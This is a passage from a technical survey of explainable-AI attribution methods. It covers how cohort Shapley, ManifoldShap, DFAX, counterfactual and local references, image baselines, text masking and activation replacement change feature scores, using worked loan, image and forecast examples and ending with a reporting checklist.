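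These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they are often far too loose. The original and altered loan models differ by at most 0.7, so the theorem limits the distance between their marginal scores to $2\sqrt3\times0.7=2.42$, but the actual distance is 0.17. The theorems show which changes can affect the scores, but not how large the effect will be for a typical model.

The main results also assume that $v(S)$ is known exactly. A conditional estimator can also produce off-data inputs if it draws replacements from a distribution that fits the data poorly, such as a single normal distribution fitted to two separate clusters. Direct regression avoids this because it never runs the model on an invented row.

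### Using only observed rows

Mase and colleagues avoid invented inputs with *cohort Shapley* values. The user decides when two values of a feature count as similar. For each coalition $S$, $v(S)$ is the average output over a cohort, the real rows that are similar to the explained input on every feature in $S$.

One of their examples has three binary features, and the combination $(1,1,0)$ cannot occur. The model $x_1x_2(1-x_3)$ outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for all the others. If the seven possible combinations are equally common, marginal removal still gives the three features of the input $(0,0,0)$ scores of −0.024, −0.024 and 0.048, while their Cohort Shapley values are all zero.

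The method needs only a list of predictions, so an analyst can apply it to a model that only its owner can run. Mase and colleagues used it on COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and measured the importance of race even though race was not an input. Race can still get credit as a proxy, as it can under conditional removal. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) notes that an analyst can average the individual scores over all defendants or over one group.

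Cohort Shapley values are conditional scores computed by exact or near matching, so they bring back the full need for matching data. On the ten loan records, they equal the exact-match scores.

The bank could treat its records as the whole population. The cohort averages would then be exact by definition, but with many features most cohorts would still contain only the explained row. Mase and colleagues also provide confidence intervals based on randomly reweighting the rows. These intervals can show how much the scores depend on particular rows, but they don't make up for matching rows missing from the dataset.

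### Discarding unrealistic draws

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise. Their method, ManifoldShap, draws replacements without conditioning and then discards every combination that falls outside a region $Z$ of realistic inputs. When the starting point is marginal removal,

$$v_Z(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})\,\big|\,(x_S,z_{\bar S})\in Z\big].$$

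If $Z$ consists of the six combinations in the loan records, the applicant's scores are 0.20 for income, 0.09 for debt and 0.08 for job. These scores are the same for the original and altered models, and are close to the original model's marginal scores. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among reference distributions that only produce inputs in $Z$, this one is as close as possible to the unrestricted distribution.

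One test of the method used a model that returns $x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.85. The model's output was then changed outside a region containing about 99.9% of the data. The table shows how often $x_2$ received a larger score than $x_1$ over 500 inputs. The unrestricted scores use interventions on the features, as marginal scores do.

| Scores | Original model | Changed model |
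|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

Conditional removal ranked $x_2$ first for more than 30% of the inputs to the original model. ManifoldShap was therefore much less sensitive to the change than the unrestricted scores and less affected by correlation than the conditional scores.

The compromise fails when realistic inputs fill only a small part of the space. In Janzing and colleagues' example of two bits that are always equal, $Z$ contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the scores equal the conditional ones, which give half the credit to the bit the model does not use. Taufiq and colleagues found the same loss of accuracy in experiments with sparse regions.

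Some of the data requirement also returns, because the analyst must first find $Z$, the region where the joint density of the features is high enough. Standard density estimates improve with more data only at the classical rate, which Taufiq and colleagues call extremely slow when there are many features. But the method only requires classifying each input as inside or outside $Z$, so estimation errors matter mainly near the boundary. Mase and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably locate that boundary.

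The second drawback is that fewer reference rows remain usable. Suppose there are ten separate pairs of features, each pair with a correlation of 0.9, and a coalition keeps one feature from each pair. A combination counts as realistic if the two features in every pair differ by no more than the 1.34 standard deviations used above. About two thirds of the draws pass for one pair, but only about 1.5% pass for all ten, which leaves about 15 of 1,000 reference rows. That is many more than exact matching would leave, and the same region can be used for every coalition, but the number of usable rows still falls as more dependent features are added.

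Enlarging $Z$ keeps more rows and brings the scores closer to marginal ones, but also includes more outputs that training did not determine.

### Comparing the predicted classes

Li and Ting remove no features at all. Their method, DFAX, works for models that assign inputs to classes. It compares how common the explained input's value of feature $j$ is among rows with the same predicted class and among all other rows:

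$$I_j=p_j(x_j\mid\text{same class})-p_j(x_j\mid\text{other classes}).$$

The method uses only real rows and their existing predictions. It estimates the distribution of one feature at a time, so it does not require matching data. Halving the error of such an estimate requires about six times as much data, regardless of the number of features.

It does this by ignoring how features work together. The earlier model outputs 1 only when two independent, evenly split bits differ. Each bit is 0 and 1 equally often in both predicted classes, so both bits score zero even though the model depends entirely on them.

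The scores also mix a feature's effect with its correlations. Suppose the bank approves applicants with an output of at least 0.5. With simple proportions, the scores for the applicant with three yeses are 1 for income, 0.6 for job and 0.2 for debt. Low debt adds 0.2 to every applicant's output, while a long job adds 0.2 only for those with a high income. Job still scores three times as high as debt because past applicants with long jobs mostly had high incomes.

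Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten tabular, text and image datasets. They replaced features with random values, starting with those each method ranked highest, and recorded the model's probability for the original class. A lower average means the method found features the model relied on. DFAX averaged 0.32, the best competing method 0.46, SHAP 0.52 and a random ranking 0.57. In the reverse test, which restores features in order and where a higher average is better, DFAX averaged 0.77 and SHAP averaged 0.55, below a random ranking at 0.58.

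These results are hard to reconcile with the method's rationale. Li and Ting reject explanations built on invented inputs, yet the random values in their tests create such inputs. They reply that the ban applies to building an explanation, not to evaluating one. But a good result shows that DFAX predicts how a model reacts to noise, which is the kind of off-data behaviour they consider irrelevant. SHAP replaces features in a similar way, so its poor result is also surprising and raises doubts about how well the comparison represents marginal scores.

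## Choosing the reference inputs

An attribution score compares the input being explained with the reference inputs that supply the replacement values. Under marginal removal, the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference population. Changing the population therefore changes both this total and how it is divided among the features. The bank can take its reference rows from all past applicants, only the approved ones, or a single person, and use each to ask a different question about the same decision.

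### One refusal, four comparisons

Suppose again that the bank approves applicants with an output of at least 0.5. A new applicant with a low income, low debt and a short time in the job gets 0.4, so the bank refuses the loan. Five of the ten past applicants reach the threshold, and all five have high incomes.

| Compared with | Average output | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten past applicants | 0.53 | −0.19 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
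| The five approved applicants | 0.78 | −0.38 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| One approved applicant: high income, low debt, long job | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |
| One approved applicant: high income, high debt, short job | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and the same refused applicant. Income's score doubles when the bank compares the refused applicant only with approved ones, because half of the full population has the same low income and adds nothing to the score. The two applicants used as single references are equally similar to the refused one, since each differs in two features, but the short time in the job accounts for a loss of 0.10 in only one of the two comparisons.

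Merrick and Taly call this a contrastive explanation, which means that the scores explain why the model gave this output instead of the outputs for the reference inputs. They draw on psychological research finding that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, a student who gets a B+ from grading software should see their work compared with work that got an A−, not with all submissions. They recommend that analysts formulate the question first, because it determines the reference population.

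The paper's example of a refused loan uses a model that predicts default on LendingClub loans. The model gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, too high for a lender that accepts 15% of applications. The average score was 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted ones.

| Feature | Score against all applicants | Score against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
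| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Some increase was inevitable because the total to be explained rose by 0.09. But debt, credit score and income, which had all scored zero, accounted for 0.07 of that rise, and the share attributed to recently opened accounts fell from about 70% to about half. A borrower who saw only the comparison with all applicants would conclude that those three features had played no part in the refusal.

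### What an average over references hides

Each marginal score is an average of scores against single reference rows, and those scores can have opposite signs. Merrick and Taly examined a model that gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than $50,000. Education's average score was −0.01. They then grouped the reference people by the resulting scores. Education raised the output by 0.08 relative to 28% of them, lowered it by 0.15 relative to 10%, and by 0.47 relative to 2%.

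Forming the groups from the scores makes the groups look more distinct than an independent split would. The cancellation is still real, and it also appeared in a model of hourly bike rentals. The hour of the day had an average score of 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, but it had the largest score of any feature against more than 60% of the reference rows.

Widely spread scores also make the average hard to estimate. The 95% interval for the hour's score ran from −36 to 15 with 100 reference rows, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

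### Reference populations near the applicant

A refused applicant may gain little from a comparison with approved people who have nothing in common with them. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses counterfactuals as the reference rows. These are inputs close to the explained one that get the other decision. In one of the paper's illustrations, a feature seems to protect the applicant from refusal when the reference rows are the whole training set. When they are nearby approved inputs, the same feature becomes the main reason for the refusal, because the model's output changes fastest along that feature.

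A score doesn't show an applicant whether to raise or lower a feature. Albini and colleagues add an arrow for each feature that points from the applicant's value towards the average of the counterfactuals. In the loan example, the five approved applicants have more debt on average than the refused one, so the arrow for debt points towards borrowing more. That would be bad advice, because low debt counts in the applicant's favour. An applicant should therefore follow an arrow only where the feature's score is unfavourable.

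Even then, the advice can fail. Time in the job has an arrow and an unfavourable score of −0.08, but increasing it alone would leave the output at 0.4, because a longer time in the job raises the output only when income is high.

Albini and colleagues used the 100 nearest counterfactuals as reference inputs on three public datasets. They found that the resulting scores guided changes to the input better than scores from the usual reference populations. They designed their measure to assess this guidance, so the result supports the method for applicants who want to reverse a decision, but not for attribution in general.

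*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) keeps all the reference rows but gives more weight to those near the input being explained. In one example, the model returns $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. If the features are independent and standard normal, and $x_2=2$, the marginal score of $x_1$ is 3.75 for every positive $x_1$. With local weights, the score shrinks as $x_1$ moves away from zero, where the model's behaviour changes.

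A local reference population can also reverse the sign of the scores' sum. If the output is 0.5 for the explained input and averages 0.6 for its neighbours and 0.3 for the whole population, the scores add up to 0.2 against the whole population and −0.1 against the neighbours.

The formula resembles the weighted average that Aas and colleagues use for conditional removal, but it measures distance on the removed features instead of the kept ones. It therefore shows the effect of small changes in the removed values rather than using the kept values to infer them. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues say that the method keeps the properties of marginal scores if the neighbourhood is small enough. With dependent features, though, it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of a standard normal $x_1$, and the model returns $x_1$. With weights of $\exp(-D^2/2)$,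 where $D$ is the distance, the scores at $x_1=x_2=1$ are 0.42 for $x_1$ and −0.08 for $x_2$. Removing $x_2$ along with $x_1$ gives distant rows less weight, which changes the average of $x_1$.

### Fewer rows, but more similar ones

A narrower population leaves fewer rows to average over. If a bank has 1,000 records and approves 15% of applicants, a comparison with approved applicants uses 150 rows. The standard error is 2.6 times as large as with all 1,000 rows if the scores are equally spread out in both groups. Local weights also reduce precision. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest that the closest quarter of the rows should hold at most three-quarters of the weight. At that limit, 1,000 weighted rows give no more precision than about 430 equally weighted ones.

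But the rows in a narrower population are often more alike, which reduces the spread. For the refused applicant, income's score has a standard error of 0.064 against all ten past applicants but only 0.020 against the five approved ones. The smaller group gives a more precise score because its members all have high incomes. Analysts should calculate the standard error for the population they choose rather than rely on a fixed minimum number of rows.

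### A single comparable case

*From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) narrows the reference as far as possible, comparing each input with one other real input. The approach was suggested by estate agents, who value a house by adjusting the price of a similar house that sold recently. For one 1,360-square-foot home in King County, Washington, three choices of reference gave very different scores for size.

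| Reference | Score for size |
|---|---|
| Marginal removal | −$97,000 |
| Conditional removal | −$316,000 |
| One comparable home, 430 square feet larger | −$27,000 |

The owner can tell what size the home was compared with only from the last score. Features that are the same in both homes get a score of zero, so a program can leave them out of the calculation. If 12 of 20 features match, 256 coalitions remain instead of about a million.

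Xu and colleagues report that pairwise scores had the expected sign more often than other methods' scores, for instance with larger size raising the price. The comparison favours their method because they could divide the pairwise score for two homes directly by the difference in size. For the other methods, they had to subtract one home's score from the other's, and the result also reflects every other difference between the homes. Similarity made little difference to one of their main summaries. The average was between $189 and $191 per square foot whether they chose the reference home by similarity, by estate agents' criteria or at random.

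A single reference has no sampling error, but the scores could still change if another comparable home were used, as they did with the two equally similar loan applicants. Xu and colleagues also point out that unusual inputs may have no good match. The same shortage of nearby data makes conditional removal difficult.

### Black pixels and black baselines

With images, the choice is often a fixed baseline, and the most common one is an all-black image. Many image explanations use Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline $r$ to the image $x$ and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way:

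$$A_i=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(r)$. If a pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, the factor $x_i-r_i$ is zero, so the pixel's score is zero. A black baseline therefore gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model recognises a black beetle by its colour.

A model with two pixels shows how much the choice of reference input matters. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the model detect a dark centre $p_1$ with a bright surround $p_2$, so that $f=(1-p_1)\,p_2$. The image has $p_1=0$ and $p_2=1$, so the output is 1, the maximum.

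| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Dark centre | Bright surround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Black or white, equally often | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model needs both pixels, but a black baseline gives all the credit to the bright one and a white baseline gives it all to the dark one. Shapley values with the same fixed baselines give identical scores here, so the problem comes from the baseline, not the gradients. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images. They also cite earlier work in which switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline could reverse the sign of most feature attributions for the same image.

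The last row of the table is an example of Expected Gradients. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes this method as averaging Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the data. It is the counterpart of marginal removal, which averages Shapley values over fixed baselines, and it needs a sample of whole images. A dark pixel now gets credit if other images are brighter at that point. A black corner still gets almost no credit if that corner is black in almost every image, which is reasonable in a comparison with those images.

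### Blurring and infilling

A blurred copy of the image is another common baseline. Making it requires no other images, but using it assumes that the information is in the fine detail. The zero scores can also return, because a pixel in the middle of a wide, evenly black patch has almost the same value after blurring, which makes $x_i-r_i$ close to zero again. The width of the blur determines which objects this affects. Sarpong and Commey give a sample report for an image classifier that specifies a Gaussian blur with a width of 30 pixels, which a reader needs to know to interpret the scores.

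Generative infilling is a form of conditional removal for images, in which a second model replaces a hidden region with content that fits the rest of the picture. A hospital with 500 chest scans will not find several that match one scan everywhere except in a small region, but a generator trained on a large collection from elsewhere can still produce plausible replacements. The hospital then needs far fewer scans of its own, but it has to assume that anatomy, equipment and disease vary across its scans in the same way as in the other collection.

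Sarpong and Commey note that the generator needs its own validation. Realistic images are not enough, because a generator that almost always fills the gap with healthy tissue can make each scan look convincing while the classifier's average output is wrong. The squared-error criterion for tabular estimators is a better check. To apply it, the hospital can hide regions in its own scans, average the classifier's outputs over several infilled versions of each scan, and compare this average with the output for the original.

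Even a perfect generator gives conditional scores, which measure how much information a feature adds to the remaining features rather than how much the classifier uses it. Given the back half of a dog, the generator will usually fill in a head, so removing the original head changes the classifier's output little and the head gets a low score, however strongly the classifier responds to heads.

### Baselines defined by the model's output

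Martino and Tschiatschek's method, FRInGe, defines missing information by the model's output instead of by a chosen baseline image. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method starts from the original image.

1. It plots the shortest route from the model's current prediction $p$ to the uniform prediction $q$. The distance between two predictions is $2\arccos\big(\sum_c\sqrt{p_cq_c}\big)$, where the sum runs over the classes.
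2. It divides the route into steps, with more of them when the prediction is further from uniform.
3. At each step, it changes the image so that the model's prediction moves to the next point on the route. Limits on the size of each change keep the steps small, and a penalty discourages rough patterns.
4. It adds up the gradients along the resulting sequence of images.

For a model with 1,000 classes that is almost certain of its answer, the distance is about 3.08. If each step may change the prediction by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, the route has 22 steps.

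Across six image classifiers, FRInGe clearly improved one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on the others. It needs no reference images, but the analyst still has to choose a reference prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek mention a tie between two selected classes as an alternative to the uniform prediction. Attributions computed from that reference would explain why the model chose one class over the other.

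Many images can leave a model undecided, and the one that FRInGe reaches depends on the model, the starting image and the limits on each step. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the original image and the final one, for which the prediction may still not be uniform. The final image need not look like a real one. FRInGe can also reach different final images for two classifiers given the same photograph, which makes their scores harder to compare than scores from a shared baseline.

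### The same forecast model with other baselines

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) varies the baseline while keeping the network fixed. It uses the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that produce chaotic motion and serve as a simple stand-in for weather. The system's path traces two wing-shaped lobes and occasionally crosses from one to the other. A neural network trained to forecast the state a short time ahead explained 99.99% of the variance on test data.

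| Method and baseline | Where the inputs seem important |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, average state | About equally on both lobes, and little near the centre |
| Integrated Gradients, extreme state on the left lobe | Almost nowhere near that state, and increasingly towards the right lobe |
| SHAP, real states near the explained one | Mostly near the centre, where small changes can send the path to the other lobe |

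The central region looks unimportant when the baseline is the average state, but it looks like the most important region when the baseline is a set of nearby states. Higgs and colleagues point out that a variable may seem important only because its value is far from the baseline's. The last row also differs from the others in method, but the first two rows differ only in the baseline.

Forecasting is hardest in the central region, so a forecaster who wants to know which measurement errors would spoil a forecast should use nearby states as references. The average state suits explaining why today's forecast is unusual, although the system may never be in that state.

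Higgs and colleagues describe the same effect in a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. For a prediction of 15.4°C for 2022, using a baseline of 0°C everywhere attributed most of the prediction to the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores explained the warming since then and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With the map for 2025 as the baseline, the difference to explain was only 0.3°C and all the scores were small.

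### Removing words

Text has no obvious equivalent of a grey pixel. Analysts can delete a word, put a mask token in its place, or sample another word.

Deleting a word needs no data, but it shortens the sentence and can reverse its meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good". Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the other words in position. BERT, a widely used language model, was trained to predict masked words, but a classifier built on it may have been trained on examples without mask tokens. Language models that only predict the next word usually have no mask token.

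Replacing words with sampled ones keeps the input close to ordinary text. Conditional samples must fit the words that remain, and the dataset soon runs out of sentences that match them. A language model trained on other text can supply the replacements instead. This is also infilling, and it depends on the same assumption about the other data.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows how much a single sampled word can matter. A BERT classifier labelled the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To score "plot" in the coalition that keeps "is fun but", the calculation has to replace "confusing" in both versions of the sentence and "plot" in one of them.

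| Replacement for "confusing" | Probability of "negative" with "plot" | Probability with "plot" replaced | Contribution of "plot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| brief | 0.03 | 0.51 ("practice") | −0.48 |
| vague | 0.71 | 0.82 ("script") | −0.11 |

With everything else the same, the probability is 0.68 higher when "confusing" is replaced with "vague" than when it is replaced with "brief". The contribution of "plot" is more than four times as large in one row as in the other. An average over a few samples can therefore depend heavily on which words happened to come up.

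Lu considers both contributions misleading because "plot" should be the second most important reason for the negative label. Lu selected that ranking by testing rankings that language researchers had proposed, so it is not independent evidence about the classifier. If we read −0.11 as a contrast, it correctly shows only that, with these other words, "plot" makes the review look less negative than "script" does.

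Lu's remedy gives more weight to replacements that reveal little about the label. Like FRInGe, it defines a missing feature by its effect on the prediction. It also moves the reference away from ordinary language, because opinion words, which are common in film reviews, count for less in the average.

Attributing the output of a large language model also requires choosing what to measure as the output and what to treat as the features. Sarpong and Commey list several candidates for the output, including the probability of one token, the probability of a whole answer and whether the answer is correct. The features could be tokens, sentences, retrieved documents or the instructions that precede a conversation. Sarpong and Commey consider the problem largely open.

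The best replacement may depend on the size of the feature. Deleting one word often leaves a broken sentence, but deleting one of five retrieved documents leaves an ordinary prompt. Replacing the document with an unrelated one measures a different effect, because the model loses the original information and the new text may also distract it.

### Replacing activations inside a network

Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks remove components in much the same way. Here the features are activations, the numbers that a neuron or larger component passes to later layers. Researchers replace these activations while the network processes an input and measure how much the result changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation, its activation on another randomly chosen input, or a constant optimised to harm the network's performance as little as possible.

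The choice of reference inputs can change a conclusion, as two invented components show. Component A has an activation of 1 or 3, equally often, and the later layers square it, so the output is 1 or 9. Component B has an activation of −2 or 2, and the later layers multiply it by 3, so the output is −6 or 6. The table shows the average squared change in the output.

| Replacement | Component A | Component B |
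|---|---|---|
| Zero | 41 | 36 |
| Average activation | 17 | 36 |
| Activation from a random input | 32 | 72 |
| Optimised constant | 16 | 36 |

Replacing activations with zeros makes component A seem more important than B, but any other replacement makes B seem more than twice as important as A. Component A's activation is never zero, and the later layers depend on its usual level. Replacing it with zero removes both this level and the variation between inputs, while replacing it with the average removes only the variation.

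The optimised constant does no more damage than zero or the average, because both are also constants. It also does no more damage on average than a random activation, which amounts to a constant chosen by chance. Its damage is therefore the least that any constant can cause, so a researcher who wants to know which components can be cut from a network may prefer it. However, it needs enough data to fit the constant and a separate set of inputs to measure the damage fairly.

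The reference population also matters when a researcher replaces a component's activation with its average. Suppose a component detects whether a text is in English. If the average comes only from English texts, the replacement changes almost nothing, so the component seems useless. An average over texts in many languages would reveal its role. Using only English texts is still the right choice for a researcher who wants to hold the language fixed and study something else.

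The choice of reference inputs also matters when adding a direction to a network's activations. Higgs and colleagues describe work on a network trained on physics simulations. Researchers compared its activations between physical regimes to find a direction that represents a concept such as a vortex. Adding this direction to the activations made vortices appear in the simulated flow, and subtracting it suppressed them. Because the direction comes from a contrast between two sets of inputs, it can also include anything else that differs between them.

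### What a report of attributions should state

Sarpong and Commey argue that baseline dependence is a fault only if researchers fail to state their baseline or if they present their scores as the only correct ones. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The right-hand column shows the answers for the refused loan applicant, compared with the five approved ones.

| Item | Statement for the refused loan |
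|---|---|
| Model and output | The loan formula; its numerical output, not the yes-or-no decision |
| Features and display | Three yes-or-no features; signed scores without rescaling |
| Reference distribution | Five past applicants with outputs of at least 0.5 |
| Value function | Marginal removal |
| Coalitions or path | All eight coalitions |
| Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity, all for this $v$ |
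| Approximation and uncertainty | No sampling of coalitions; standard error of 0.02 for income if the five represent a larger group |
| Sanity check | Random coefficients in the formula give different scores |
| Faithfulness or stability | A high income alone raises the output to 0.7; a long job alone leaves it at 0.4 |
| Known failure modes | With debt and job kept, every replacement creates a combination that no past applicant had |

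The uncertainty item is easy to get wrong. One of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports, on a credit-risk model, uses 1,000 reference rows from the training data and an exact algorithm for trees, and states that there is no sampling error. This is true of the scores only if those 1,000 rows are the whole reference population, not a sample from a larger one.

No item explicitly requires the analyst to report how they estimated a conditional average. A report that states only "conditional removal" could be based on matching rows, a Gaussian model or a generator trained on other data, which can give very different scores. The report should also name the estimator, the data it used and its error on held-out rows.
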